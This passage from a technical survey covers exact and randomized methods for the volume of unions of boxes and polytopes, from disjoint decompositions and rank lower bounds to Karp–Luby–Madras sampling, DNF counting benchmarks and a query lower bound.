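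Listing cells usually produces far more pieces than subtraction. The sides of A, B and C divide their union into 13 unit squares, whereas subtraction produces three rectangles. For boxes, both methods are much slower than Chan's algorithm. If n/2 horizontal strips cross n/2 vertical ones, subtraction keeps the horizontal strips whole and cuts each vertical strip into n/2 + 1 parts. With 1,000 strips, subtraction produces 251,000 rectangles, while a sweep over the same input needs 2,000 updates.

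### Software and merging

Much of the software for these operations comes from control theory. A controller can store its decisions in advance as a list of polytopes, each with an affine rule that applies when the system's state lies inside it. Computing such lists involves many set differences, and shorter lists need less memory. The MATLAB package Multi-Parametric Toolbox contains the polytope operations that Baotić describes. *Multi-Parametric Toolbox 3.0* (Herceg, Kvasnica and colleagues, 2013) presents a complete rewrite whose geometric library is also meant for problems outside control. In *Implementation of Polyhedral Operations in CORA 2024*, Wetzlinger, Kotsev and colleagues (2024) say that nobody maintains the toolbox any longer, so they wrote a polytope class for CORA, a MATLAB tool for verifying dynamical systems.

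Repeated cutting also leaves pieces with many redundant inequalities, which slow down later steps. Finding them takes about one linear program per inequality. Wetzlinger and colleagues mention a faster first pass that computes the smallest box around the polytope with 2d linear programs, then drops every inequality that holds strictly throughout the box.

Merging can then reduce the number of pieces. *Optimal Complexity Reduction of Piecewise Affine Models based on Hyperplane Arrangements* (Geyer, Torrisi and Morari, 2004) uses the sign vectors to find cells that can be merged. Two cells together form a convex polytope exactly when their sign vectors differ in one place, because then only one hyperplane separates them. Checking this requires no further linear programs.

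Their algorithm encloses the cells to merge in the smallest polytope that the hyperplanes allow, and splits this polytope along one hyperplane. It repeats this on each half, stopping when a half contains only cells to merge or none of them. For the 13 unit squares, it can first split the square [0,4] × [0,4] at y = 2. The lower half is A, and splitting the remaining cells at x = 2 gives the other two rectangles found by subtraction. The algorithm tries all useful hyperplanes and keeps the best result, so no other division along the existing hyperplanes has fewer pieces.

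One of their two-dimensional examples is a controller with 252 polytopes and 19 different rules. Extending the facets gave 135 lines and 5,200 cells, and merging cells with the same rule left 39 polytopes. This took 4.5 minutes on a 2004 computer, including about two minutes for merging. The effort is worthwhile for a controller that will use the list many times. For a single volume computation, merging saves time only if measuring the pieces takes longer than merging them, which is unlikely in the plane.

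### A union that needs exponentially many disjoint boxes

When the dimension isn't fixed, even the best possible division can be enormous. Take the unit cube in 2n dimensions and call the coordinates x_1, …, x_n and y_1, …, y_n. Let box i consist of the points with x_i ≥ 1/2 and y_i ≥ 1/2, and no restriction on the other coordinates. Each box has volume 1/4. A point lies outside box i with probability 3/4, independently for each i because the boxes restrict different coordinates, so

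U = 1 − (3/4)^n.

The formula is one line long, but dividing this union into disjoint boxes takes at least 2^n − 1 boxes. For a union of 50 boxes in 100 dimensions, the minimum is about 10^15.

To prove it, cut every axis at 1/2. This divides the cube into 4^n cells of equal volume. Arrange them in a table with one row for each choice of halves for the x-coordinates and one column for each choice for the y-coordinates. Writing 1 for an upper half and 0 for a lower half, enter the fraction of each cell that the union covers. This is 1 if the row and the column both have a 1 in the same position, and 0 otherwise. For n = 2 the table is:

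| x-halves | y: 00 | y: 01 | y: 10 | y: 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 01 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 11 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the same kind of table for a single box, with sides anywhere, each entry is the fraction of a cell that the box covers. This fraction is a product of one factor per axis. The product of the x-axis factors depends only on the row, and the product of the y-axis factors depends only on the column. All rows are therefore multiples of a single row, so the matrix has rank 1 (or 0, if it contains only zeros), where the rank is the number of linearly independent rows. The rank of a sum of matrices is at most the sum of their ranks.

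If r disjoint boxes fill the union, their tables add up to the table of the union, so r is at least the rank of that table. It remains to find this rank. Let D_n be the table with all zeros and ones exchanged, so that an entry is 1 when row and column have no 1 in common. Sorting rows and columns by their first digit splits D_n into four blocks:

D_n = [ D_{n−1}, D_{n−1} ; D_{n−1}, 0 ].

If D_{n−1} is invertible, so is D_n. If D_n maps a vector with halves u and v to zero, the lower blocks give D_{n−1}u = 0, so u = 0, and the upper blocks then give v = 0. Since D_1 is invertible, every D_n has full rank 2^n. The table of the union is the all-ones matrix, which has rank 1, minus D_n, so its rank is at least 2^n − 1.

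Subtraction produces exactly this number of pieces, and no other way of cutting into boxes produces fewer. Removing an earlier box from a piece leaves two parts, one with x_i < 1/2 and one with x_i ≥ 1/2 and y_i < 1/2. Box 1 stays whole, box 2 becomes two pieces, box 3 becomes four, and the total is 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^{n−1} = 2^n − 1.

*Circuit Treewidth, Sentential Decision, and Query Compilation* (2017) gives the Boolean version of the rank bound for pieces more general than boxes, which combine any set of x-values with any set of y-values. The proof above also covers such pieces, since it only needs each piece to be the product of a row factor and a column factor. *A Lower Bound on Unambiguous Context Free Grammars via Communication Complexity* (Mengel and Vinall-Smeeth, 2024) proves a bound of 2^{Ω(n)} for the discrete version even if each piece may split the coordinates into two groups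 differently. Each group must contain at least a third of the coordinates, and one must be consecutive in the order x_1, …, x_n, y_1, …, y_n. The rank argument no longer works because different pieces factor in different ways. Their proof instead uses two classes of points such that the union contains many more of one class than of the other, while every piece contains nearly equal numbers of both. Neither result covers arbitrary polytopes, since a slanted facet can involve all the coordinates at once.

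### Disjoint sums in logic and network reliability

In logic, a disjoint sum of products is a DNF formula in which no two terms can be true at once, so its solutions can be counted by adding the counts for each term. Since counting is #P-hard for DNF in general, no fast method can rewrite every DNF formula in this form unless every problem in #P can be solved quickly. *Compact DSOP and partial DSOP Forms* (Bernasconi, Ciriani and colleagues, 2012) cites a function, published by Tsutomu Sasao in 1995, that can be written with n terms in 2n variables but needs 2^n − 1 terms if they have to be disjoint. These counts are the same as for the boxes above.

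Their own method chooses which terms to leave whole in order to keep the number of pieces small. Suppose one term fixes five variables and overlaps another that fixes three, with two variables in common. Subtracting the first from the second leaves at least 5 − 2 = 3 pieces, so keeping the first whole adds at least two terms. The weight of a term is the sum of these increases over all the terms it overlaps. If we count sides instead of variables, A and B in the running example have weight 0 and C has weight 4, which explains why starting with C was a bad choice. The method favours large terms with low weight, and simplifies the remaining formula as it goes.

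Bernasconi and colleagues tested it on standard benchmark circuits and compared it with ESPRESSO, a widely used program for simplifying logic.

| Circuit | Inputs | Terms, overlap allowed | Disjoint terms, ESPRESSO | Disjoint terms, weight method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rd84 | 8 | 255 | 255 | 255 |
| max1024 | 10 | 274 | 775 | 334 |
| misex3 | 14 | 690 | 2,349 | 1,032 |
| alu4 | 14 | 575 | 3,551 | 881 |
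| cordic | 23 | 914 | 22,228 | 9,893 |

Making the terms disjoint adds few terms in most of these circuits, but for cordic the number rises more than tenfold. An earlier method did better on cordic, with 6,687 terms. The comparison covers small functions whose overlapping form was already short, so it is encouraging only for similar inputs. Finding the smallest disjoint form is also hard. Bernasconi and colleagues prove that the version in which some assignments may be covered any number of times is NP-hard.

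Engineers use the same procedure to compute the reliability of networks. Suppose each link i works independently with known probability p_i, and the network works if every link on at least one path from entrance to exit works. Draw a coordinate z_i uniformly between 0 and 1 for each link, and let the link work when z_i is at most p_i. Each path then corresponds to a box with a corner at the origin, and the reliability is the volume of the union of these boxes.

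J. A. Abraham's algorithm of 1979 makes the paths disjoint one link at a time, exactly as polytope subtraction does with inequalities. Anrig and Beichelt (2000), in *Disjoint Sum Forms in Reliability Theory*, work through a bridge network with five links. Its paths use links 1 and 4, links 2 and 5, links 1, 3 and 5, or links 2, 3 and 4. The four paths become five disjoint cases:

| Links that work | Links that fail | Probability if every p_i = 0.9 |
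|---|---|---|
| 1, 4 | none required | 0.81 |
| 2, 5 | 1 | 0.081 |
| 1, 2, 5 | 4 | 0.0729 |
| 1, 3, 5 | 2, 4 | 0.00729 |
| 2, 3, 4 | 1, 5 | 0.00729 |
| Total | | 0.97848 |

Adding the four path probabilities without correcting for overlap would give 3.078. Anrig and Beichelt note that the running times of such algorithms generally grow exponentially with the system's complexity.

The pieces can be shapes other than boxes, provided their volumes are easy to compute. The second and third rows of the table together cover the case in which links 2 and 5 work but links 1 and 4 don't both work. Its probability is 0.81 · (1 − 0.81) = 0.1539, the sum of the two rows. Heidtmann (1989), in *Smaller sums of disjoint products by subproduct inversion*, negates whole groups of links in this way. For a network with 12 components and 24 minimal paths, this produced 41 disjoint terms, compared with 71 from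 Abraham's algorithm.

The same idea avoids the blow-up in the example with 2n dimensions. The part of box i outside all earlier boxes can remain a single piece, with volume (1/4)·(3/4)^{i−1}, and the n pieces add up to 1 − (3/4)^n. The volumes have this product form because the boxes restrict separate coordinates. When boxes share coordinates, the probabilities no longer multiply, and computing the volume of one piece can be as hard as computing that of a union.

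## Random sampling that corrects for overlap

If a small relative error is acceptable, random sampling avoids the exponential running time of inclusion–exclusion and of cutting the union into disjoint boxes. For n boxes in d dimensions, it takes time proportional to n·d.

### Why a surrounding box is not enough

Suppose a box of known volume W encloses the union. The simplest method draws points uniformly at random from this box and multiplies W by the fraction that land in the union. In the running example, the union of A, B and C fills 13/16 of the square [0,4] × [0,4], so the method works well.

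Sampling uniformly from a bounding box fails when the union fills a tiny share of the box, just as it does for a single body. For example, 100 cubes of side 1/2 inside the unit cube in 30 dimensions each have volume 2^−30, so a random point has at most a 1 in 10 million chance of landing in their union. An estimate from a million points then has at least a 91% chance of being zero.

The number of points needed depends on the relative variance, the variance of the result for one point divided by the square of its mean. Here it equals W/U − 1. Averaging s independent points divides it by s, so a standard error of 10% takes at least a billion points for the 100 cubes. The method can need this many points even when the union doesn't look small. *Estimating #DNF* (Chakrabarty, 2021) gives the example of a formula that 1.9^d of the 2^d assignments satisfy. For d = 1,000, the ratio (2/1.9)^d is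 about 10^22.

### Drawing points from the pieces

Karp and Luby's method of 1983 never draws a point outside the union. It takes two steps:

1. Choose a piece P_i with probability |P_i|/V.
2. Draw a uniformly random point x in P_i.

Points in several pieces are sampled more often than points in only one. Each piece containing x contributes (|P_i|/V)·(1/|P_i|) = 1/V to the probability density at x, so the density is k(x)/V. An estimator has to correct for the factor k(x), which it can do in several ways.

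The first-piece estimator counts x only if P_i is the first piece on the list that contains it. Each point of the union therefore counts through exactly one piece, so the probability of counting a point is U/V, and the estimate is V times the fraction counted. In the example, this fraction is 13/20 on average. Oveis Gharan (2026), in *DNF Counting and Unreliability*, explains the method as plain sampling from an artificial space that holds one copy of each point for every piece containing it. The copies have total volume V, and the counted ones have total volume U. Since no point has more than n copies, U/V is at least 1/n, however small the union is. The relative variance, V/U − 1, is therefore at most n − 1.

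The counted part of each piece is what remains after subtracting all earlier pieces, but the estimator never has to construct it. Checking whether earlier pieces contain x is enough. Consider the 50 boxes in 100 dimensions for which any division into disjoint boxes needs about 10^15 of them. They have V = 12.5 and U very close to 1, so about 115,000 points give a standard error of 1%. (Plain sampling would do even better in this case, because the boxes fill almost the whole unit cube.)

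The depth estimator averages V/k(x) instead. Given x, each of the k(x) pieces containing it is equally likely to have been chosen, so the first-piece estimator counts x with probability 1/k(x). Replacing the yes-or-no result with this probability keeps the same mean and reduces the variance. For ten coincident boxes, the first-piece estimator counts one point in ten on average, while the depth estimator gives the exact volume, V/10, from every point.

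Dividing the results by V makes the two variances easy to compare. For the first-piece estimator, the variance per point is

(U/V)·(1 − U/V) = 0.65 · 0.35 = 0.2275.

For the depth estimator, it is

(1/V)·Σ r_k/k − (U/V)² = (7 + 5/2 + 1/3)/20 − 0.4225 ≈ 0.069,

so the depth estimator needs about 3.3 times fewer points. Owen, Maximov and Chertkov (2017), in *Importance sampling the union of rare events with an application to power*, prove that its relative variance is at most (n + 1/n − 2)/4 for any overlap pattern. The worst case is a union with depth 1 in one half of its volume and depth n in the other.

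For example, suppose a box of volume 2 contains 999 coincident copies of a box of volume 1. Then U = 2 and V = 1,001. On average, 1,000 of every 1,001 sampled points fall in the half of the large box that the copies cover, where V/k(x) = 1.001. The remaining point falls in the other half, where V/k(x) = 1,001. The estimate is correct on average, but a run of 100 points has a 90% chance of missing the half without copies and returning 1.001, about half the true volume. That is less than the volume of the largest box, so comparing the estimate with the volumes of single pieces is a useful check.

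### Estimating depth by random tests

Both estimators may need to test x against almost every piece. With about n/ε² points and n tests per point, estimating the volume of a union of n boxes takes O(n²d/ε²) time at a fixed success probability. Karp, Luby and Neal Madras removed a factor of n in 1989 by estimating 1/k(x) instead of computing it.

After drawing x, their algorithm picks pieces uniformly at random, with replacement, until it finds one that contains x. Each pick succeeds with probability k(x)/n, so the number of picks t has mean n/k(x). The mean of V·t/n is therefore again U.

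The average number of tests per point falls as the overlap grows. Multiplying the density k(x)/V by the expected wait n/k(x) and integrating over the union gives an average of nU/V, which is about n when the pieces are nearly disjoint and much smaller when they overlap heavily. Heavy overlap also means that more points are needed. The relative variance per point is at most 2V/U, so 2V/(Uε²) points bring the relative standard error down to ε. The expected total is therefore at most 2n/ε² tests, whatever the overlap.

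For three boxes, the random waits add more noise than they save in tests:

| Estimator | Result for one point, divided by V | Variance | Average tests per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| First piece | 1 or 0 | 0.2275 | 0.7 |
| Depth | 1/k(x) | 0.069 | 2 |
| Waiting time | t/3 | 0.344 | 1.95 |

In the first row, the boxes are in the order A, B, C, and testing stops at the first earlier box that contains the point. The waiting-time estimator has an advantage only when n is large.

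### A fixed number of steps

Bringmann and Friedrich carried this algorithm over from finite sets to continuous shapes. It fixes the total number T of membership tests in advance and draws new points until it has used them all. If it has completed the waits for M points by then, it returns

Û = T·V/(n·M).

With exact oracles for volumes, random points and membership, the error is at most a factor 1 ± ε with probability at least 3/4 for

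T = 24 ln 2 · (1 + ε)·n/ε².

For A, B and C with ε = 0.1, T is about 5,490. At 1.95 tests per point, the algorithm completes about 2,815 points, and the formula gives 13.0.

The constant 24 ln 2 comes from a bound on the waiting times. The estimate is too large if M is too small, which happens when the waits take more than 1 + ε times as long as expected. For the first j points, the probability of this is at most e^{−(U/V)·ε²·j/8}. Substituting the critical number of points, j = T·V/(nU(1 + ε)), cancels U and V and leaves e^{−3 ln 2} = 1/8. The probability that the estimate is too small has the same bound, so the total failure probability is at most 1/4. Because U and V cancel, the algorithm can choose T without knowing the overlap. For a general failure probability δ, the same calculation gives T = 8(1 + ε)·ln(2/δ)·n/ε².

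For n = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, T is about 1.8 million at a success probability of 3/4 and about 3.2 million at 95%. The other estimators need fewer points but far more tests. The first two rows below use Chebyshev's inequality, which guarantees a success probability of at least 3/4 when the number of points is 4/ε² times the relative variance.

| Estimator, n = 1,000 and ε = 0.1 | Points, at most | Tests, at most |
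|---|---|---|
| First piece | 399,600 | 4 × 10^8 |
| Depth | 99,800 | 10^8 |
| Waiting time with fixed T | 1.8 million | 1.8 million |

Each of the three oracles takes O(d) time for a box, so the whole algorithm takes O(nd/ε²) time. At a billion steps per second, it takes less than half a second on 10,000 boxes in ten dimensions with ε = 0.1, and about half a minute with ε = 0.01. Chan's exact algorithm would take about 3,200 years. *Approximating Klee's Measure and a Lower Bound for Union Volume Estimation* proves that no algorithm restricted to the three oracles can improve on the order n/ε².

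The method also works for shapes other than boxes. Bringmann and Friedrich list balls, cylinders and their higher-dimensional relatives, and note that any affine image of a suitable shape is also suitable. This includes triangles, which are all affine images of one triangle. Estimating the area of a union of n triangles takes O(n/ε²) time, while the simple exact method takes O(n² log n). For general polytopes, the volumes and random points are only approximate, and the analysis has to account for their errors.

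Estimating a union's volume with small relative error doesn't guarantee a small relative error for the volume left uncovered, as with DNF formulas and their negations. For boxes in a unit cube that all share a corner, Bringmann and Friedrich prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the uncovered volume even within a factor of 2^{d^{1−c}}, for any constant c > 0, unless randomized algorithms can solve every problem in NP in polynomial time. A small absolute error is much easier to guarantee, because plain sampling from the cube is enough.

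### Unions with too many pieces to list

Sampling can also help when there are exponentially many pieces, provided that a few account for nearly all the volume. Network reliability is an example. A cut is a set of links whose failure disconnects the network, and the probability of disconnection is the volume of a union with one box per cut. A network with v nodes can have exponentially many cuts, but David Karger proved in 1995 that at most v^{2α} of them have no more than α times as many links as the smallest cut.

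Oveis Gharan explains how this leads to an FPRAS when all links fail independently with the same probability. Let q be the probability that every link in a smallest cut fails. If q is at least ε/v⁴, disconnection is common enough for plain simulation to work in polynomial time. If q is smaller, the algorithm can apply Karp and Luby's method to the v⁴ smallest cuts and ignore the others, which together add at most εq to the total. For 100 nodes there may still be 10^8 cuts to process, so the argument is mainly a proof that the time is polynomial.

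### Deciding when to stop

The bounds above are for the worst overlap. If the pieces are nearly disjoint, U/V is close to 1 and the first-piece estimator needs about n times fewer points than its worst-case bound. This saving is hard to exploit because U/V is unknown.

Paul Dagum, Karp, Luby and Sheldon Ross solved this problem in *An Optimal Algorithm for Monte Carlo Estimation* (2000). Their stopping rule adds up sample results, each between 0 and 1, until the sum reaches a threshold that depends only on ε and δ. The estimate of the mean is the threshold divided by the number of points. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the threshold is about 1,167. With the first-piece estimator, the sum reaches it after about 1,800 points for A, B and C, where U/V = 0.65, and after about 117,000 points if U/V = 0.01.

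A second algorithm in the same paper also adapts to the variance. It runs the stopping rule to get a rough mean, estimates the variance, and uses both to decide how many points to draw for the final estimate. This helps with the depth estimator, whose variance is often small. No method that works for all distributions of values between 0 and 1 can reduce the number of points by more than a constant factor.

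These rules require bounded results, so they don't apply to the waiting-time estimator, whose waits have no upper limit. Burkhardt, Harris and Schmitt (2026), in *Scalable Algorithms for Approximate DNF Model Counting*, found an estimator that is bounded and still rarely tests every piece. After choosing a piece and drawing x in it, their algorithm draws a random whole number R with

Pr[R = r] = 1/(r(r + 1)).

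It then starts a count at 1 for the chosen piece and goes through the other pieces in a fixed order, adding 1 for each piece that contains x. The trial fails and stops as soon as the count exceeds R. If the list ends first, the trial succeeds, so success means R ≥ k(x). Since 1/(r(r + 1)) = 1/r − 1/(r + 1), the probabilities from r = k(x) onwards add up to 1/k(x), and the overall success rate is U/V.

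For a point in all three of A, B and C, R is 1 with probability 1/2, and the trial stops at the second box. R is 2 with probability 1/6, and the trial stops at the third box. Otherwise, with probability 1/3, the trial succeeds. The algorithm repeats trials until it has a fixed number of successes, about 750 for ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. If the pieces are arranged randomly enough, the expected number of tests is of order n·log(2V/U)·log(1/δ)/ε². This is a logarithmic factor more than for the waiting-time estimator, but going through the pieces in a fixed order suits computer memory much better than jumping between them at random.

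### Half-spaces under a normal distribution

The depth estimator can also measure a union's probability under any distribution instead of its volume. Owen and colleagues use it to find the probability that a normally distributed point violates at least one of many linear constraints. Each constraint excludes a half-space of known probability. Drawing a point from one half-space is easy because the point's component perpendicular to the boundary comes from the tail of a one-dimensional normal distribution, and its other components keep their usual distribution.

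The paper applies the method to the failure of electrical grids with random supply and demand. A model of the Polish grid at its winter peak has 326 random inputs and 5,772 constraints on phase differences between connected nodes. With 10,000 sample points, the estimated probability of a violation is 3.7 × 10^−23, with a standard error of 0.24% of that estimate. Plain sampling would need about 3 × 10^22 points to produce one violation on average.

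The estimate is impressively precise, but much simpler bounds are already close in this case. The probability of the most likely single violation, 3.6 × 10^−23, is a lower bound, and the sum of all the probabilities, 4.2 × 10^−23, is an upper bound. Sampling helps more when the overlap is larger. In a model of the European grid with 7,936 constraints and a tight limit on the phase differences, the lower bound is 0.0018, the upper bound is 0.0041, and the sampling estimate is 0.0029.

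Owen and colleagues also compared the sampler with mvtnorm, a standard package for normal probabilities, on a polygon with 360 sides. When the probability of falling outside the polygon was about 1.5 × 10^−8, the sampler's mean squared relative error was about 0.0005 and mvtnorm's was 0.44. When the probability was 0.135, mvtnorm was far more accurate, with an error of about 10^−7 compared with the sampler's 0.0004. The sampler is therefore best suited to rare events. Another method, which integrates along random lines through the centre, was almost exact on the polygon. But on random half-spaces in 20 to 500 dimensions, its estimates were usually below a known lower bound, once by a factor of more than 10^30.

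A reported error of zero can be misleading. In one run on the European grid, none of the 10,000 points violated two constraints, so every result was V and the sample variance was zero. The true share of points with depth 2 could still be up to about 0.03%, which would make the estimate about 0.015% too high. An error of that size is harmless here.

### Measurements on DNF formulas

The most extensive tests of these estimators come from DNF counting, where the width of a term is the number of variables it fixes. *Not All FPRASs are Equal* (Meel, Shrotri and Vardi, 2019) compared five programs. Three use the estimators described above: the first-piece and depth estimators, each with a stopping rule from Dagum and colleagues, and the algorithm of Karp, Luby and Madras. The other two use hashing. They add random parity constraints that divide the assignments into cells of roughly equal size,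 count the solutions in one cell, and multiply by the number of cells.

The main test had 1,080 random formulas with 100,000 variables and 10,000 to 800,000 terms of width 3 to 43. The programs had 500 seconds per formula and a very loose target of ε = 0.8 and δ = 0.36. DNFApproxMC, a hashing program, solved every formula, while the other four programs each timed out on at least 100. At width 3, DNFApproxMC took less than a second, and the others timed out on every formula with at least 100,000 terms. From width 23 up, the first-piece program and the Karp–Luby–Madras program were the fastest.

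The ratio U/V explains the difference. A term of width 3 holds for one eighth of all assignments, so 100,000 such terms have a total V of 12,500 times the number of assignments. U/V is therefore at most 0.00008. At width 23, the same number of terms covers about 1% of all assignments with very little overlap, so U/V is close to 1. The formulas of width 3 are hard only for these programs, because almost every assignment satisfies them and plain sampling from all assignments would solve them immediately.

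Meel and colleagues also measured errors on 228 smaller formulas with known counts:

| Program | Mean error | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| Depth estimator | 0.1% | 4% |
| First-piece estimator | 0.7% | 20% |
| Karp–Luby–Madras | 11% | 55% |
| DNFApproxMC | 9% | 36% |
| SymbolicDNFApproxMC, the other hashing program | 21% | 42% |

All the errors were well below the permitted 80%. The depth estimator was the most accurate but much slower than the other two sampling programs, because it tests every term for every point.

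In 2023, *Engineering an Efficient Approximate DNF-Counter* by Soos, Aggarwal and colleagues introduced Pepin, which adapts an algorithm for pieces that arrive one at a time. The tests used the same formula generator, tolerances and time limit on 900 formulas. Pepin solved all of them, in an average of 3.9 seconds. The Karp–Luby–Madras program solved 780 and averaged 158 seconds, with each timeout counted as 1,000 seconds. Timeouts account for about 133 of those 158 seconds, so the reported 40-fold speedup depends heavily on the time limit. The results for DNFApproxMC are also hard to reconcile with the earlier study. DNFApproxMC solved only 511 formulas, and at width 3 no older program solved more than 60 of 180.

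Much of Pepin's speed comes from delaying random choices. A sampled assignment starts with values only for the variables in the chosen term. The program draws a value for any other variable only when it first needs that value to test another term, and it never draws most of these values.

Burkhardt and colleagues applied the same idea to the Karp–Luby–Madras algorithm and compared it with their own. They also designed new test formulas in which many terms share a few fixed variables, so that the fraction of satisfying assignments does not approach 1 as the formulas grow. The table gives running times in seconds for ε = δ = 0.05 on formulas with as many terms as variables. A dash means the running time was more than a day.

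| Variables | Pepin | Karp–Luby–Madras | The same with delayed choices | New algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^3 | 288 | 4.0 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 10^4 | 5,579 | 245 | 7.9 | 1.2 |
| 10^5 | – | 19,836 | 112 | 12 |
| 10^6 | – | – | 2,175 | 139 |
| 10^7 | – | – | 27,104 | 1,583 |
| 10^8 | – | – | – | 22,902 |

Pepin and the Karp–Luby–Madras program have now swapped places. Burkhardt and colleagues attribute this to the stricter tolerances, since Pepin keeps all its samples in memory and needs more of them as ε falls. In separate tests on small formulas, Pepin was the only program that sometimes fell short of its guaranteed confidence level.

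At 10^5 variables, delaying the random choices makes the Karp–Luby–Madras algorithm about 177 times faster, and the new algorithm is another 9 times faster. Most of the improvement at that size therefore comes from generating less randomness, not from the new estimator. Delaying the choices also works for boxes that restrict only a few of many coordinates. If every box restricts every coordinate, a test can still stop at the first coordinate that lies outside the box. Polytopes benefit less because a single slanted inequality can involve all the coordinates of a point.

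## A limit on query-only estimation and a faster method for boxes

The Karp–Luby–Madras algorithm estimates the volume of a union with about n/ε² oracle queries, so halving the permitted error quadruples the number of queries. Bringmann, Larsen and colleagues (2025) proved in *Approximating Klee's Measure Problem and a Lower Bound for Union Volume Estimation* that no algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor if it learns about the pieces only through volumes, random points and membership tests. The same paper gives an algorithm for boxes that avoids this limit by reading their coordinates. In a fixed dimension, its running time grows as n + 1/ε² instead of n/ε², up to logarithmic factors, but those factors are so large that it is slower than Karp–Luby–Madras at realistic sizes.

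### Two pieces and 1/ε² queries

The lower bound starts from the Gap-Hamming problem, which involves two lists x and y, each of T signs (+1 or −1). Their inner product x·y is the number of positions where the lists agree minus the number where they differ. It is known to be either at least √T or at most −√T, and the task is to decide which. Piotr Indyk and David Woodruff showed in 2005 that this requires reading Ω(T) signs. Intuitively, if half the positions remain unread, their contribution to x·y typically varies by about √(T/2), which is comparable to the gap.

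To turn the signs into areas, draw T columns, each with one unit square above a horizontal line and one below it. Piece X takes the upper square of column i if x_i = +1 and the lower square if x_i = −1. Piece Y does the same for y. A column then adds 1 to the area of the union if the signs agree and 2 if they differ. If D columns differ, U = T + D and x·y = T − 2D, so

x·y = 3T − 2U.

In the slides for a talk on their paper, *A Lower Bound for Union Volume Estimation and Approximating Klee’s Measure Problem*, Bringmann, Larsen and colleagues use the example x = (+1, −1, +1, +1, −1) and y = (+1, +1, −1, −1, −1). The lists agree in the first and last positions and differ in the other three, so the union has area 2 + 3·2 = 8, and x·y = 15 − 2·8 = −1.

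An accurate enough estimate of the area therefore solves the sign problem. For T = 1,000, the promise means U is either at most 1,484 or at least 1,516, and an estimate within 1% distinguishes the two cases. In general, an error ε of about 1/(3√T) is small enough, so T can be as large as about 1/(9ε²).

Each query reveals at most one sign. A volume query always returns T, so it reveals none, and a random point or a membership test gives information about only one column. Estimating the area of the union of just two pieces therefore takes Ω(1/ε²) queries.

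### Hiding the signs among n pieces

With n pieces, an algorithm also has to query every piece, since a piece it ignores could be larger than all the others combined. This gives Ω(n + 1/ε²), the best lower bound known before the paper. To raise the bound to Ω(n/ε²), the construction has to make each sign about n times harder to find.

The construction cuts every unit square of X into n vertical slices and gives one slice to each of n new pieces, X_1, …, X_n, in a random order chosen separately for each column. It does the same with Y. The union stays the same, but a membership test is now usually uninformative. To find x_i, an algorithm can pick a point in the upper half of column i and test whether X_j contains it. Even if x_i = +1, only one of the n pieces contains that point, so a single test succeeds with probability 1/n, and a negative answer may mean only that the slice belongs to another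 piece.

Random points would still reveal a sign every time, because every piece consists entirely of slices. To prevent this, the construction adds the same strip, of length T and height 1, to every piece, placing it between the upper and lower squares. The strip has area T, while the slices of one piece have total area T/n. A random point from the piece therefore lands in a slice with probability 1/(n + 1). Otherwise it lands in the strip, where it reveals nothing. Because all the pieces share the strip, it adds only T to the area of the union, so the accuracy needed changes only by a constant factor.

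Each query now reveals a sign with probability of order 1/n. Since an algorithm needs Ω(T) signs, it must make Ω(nT) = Ω(n/ε²) queries. Having 2n pieces instead of n affects only the constant.

The pieces are simple shapes with equal areas. Each is a polygon in the plane with horizontal and vertical sides, shaped like a comb with teeth above and below the strip. The bound also holds for algorithms that do more than Karp, Luby and Madras's. Bringmann and colleagues allow an algorithm to inspect the coordinates of the random points and to test any point, but not to inspect the coordinates of the pieces.

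Unlike most lower bounds for exact computation, this one doesn't depend on an unproved hypothesis, so the refutations of autumn 2026 don't affect it. Bhore, Bringmann and colleagues consider the problem fully understood for a fixed list of pieces in the oracle model (*Dynamic and Streaming Algorithms for Union Volume Estimation*, 2026).

The bound doesn't apply to algorithms that read the pieces' descriptions. But reading them wouldn't help much in this construction, because the descriptions are long. Each comb has T teeth and thus about 4T corners, so writing down all the combs takes on the order of n/ε² numbers. A box takes only 2d numbers to describe, regardless of ε.

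### Sorting boxes by shape

The algorithm for boxes scatters random points evenly over the union and counts them. At a density of p points per unit volume, the number of points is about p·U, so dividing the count by p gives an estimate of the volume U. The difficulty is scattering the points evenly without testing each one against all n boxes.

A grid makes this easy if the boxes have roughly the same shape as its cells. The algorithm therefore puts two boxes in the same class if, on every axis, both side lengths lie between the same two consecutive powers of 2. If the boxes in a class have side lengths between 2^{L_i} and 2^{L_i+1} on each axis i, the class gets a grid whose cells have side length 2^{L_i} on that axis. Every box in the class then touches at most three cells per axis, or 3^d in total.

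The full procedure is as follows:

1. Run the Karp–Luby–Madras algorithm with a loose tolerance to get a rough estimate U₀ within a constant factor of U. This takes O(n) queries.
2. Set the density p to about 1/(ε²·U₀).
3. For each class, list the grid cells that its boxes touch, each cell once, and scatter random points over these cells with density p.
4. Discard every point that lies in no box of the class.
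5. Discard every remaining point that lies in a box of a later class.
6. Divide the number of points left by p.

Step 5 corrects for overlap between classes, much as the first-piece estimator corrects for overlap between pieces. It counts each point of the union only in the last class that contains it. Overlap within a class needs no correction because the points come from disjoint cells rather than from the boxes.

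The number of points in each class follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. About pU ≈ 1/ε² points remain at the end, with a standard deviation of about 1/ε, so the relative error is about ε.

The boxes A, B and C of the running example belong to three different classes. With the classes in that order and a density of 100 points per unit area, the average numbers of points are:

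| Class | Cell size | Cells touched | Points scattered | In the class's box | In no later class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 × 2 | 1 | 800 | 800 | 300 |
| B | 2 × 4 | 1 | 800 | 800 | 600 |
| C | 2 × 2 | 4 | 1,600 | 400 | 400 |
| Total | | | 3,200 | 2,000 | 1,300 |

Dividing 1,300 by 100 gives the correct area of 13. The standard deviation of the final count is √1300 ≈ 36, or about 3%.

In a fixed dimension d, Step 4 keeps at least a constant fraction of the points on average. Each box is at least as long as a cell on every axis, so it fills at least 1/2^d of one of the cells it touches. All the other cells it touches are neighbours of that one, and a cell and its neighbours number 3^d. The cells touched by a class therefore have at most 6^d times the volume that the class covers. In the plane, this means Step 4 keeps at least one point in 36 on average.

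Steps 4 and 5 use orthogonal range searching, which organizes the boxes in advance so that the algorithm can quickly check whether any of them contains a given point. One data structure for this nests segment trees like Bentley's, with one level of trees per axis. A query takes O(log^{d+1} n) steps, even when restricted to boxes in later classes. These searches require the boxes' coordinates, which the oracles don't provide.

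### How much the classes overlap

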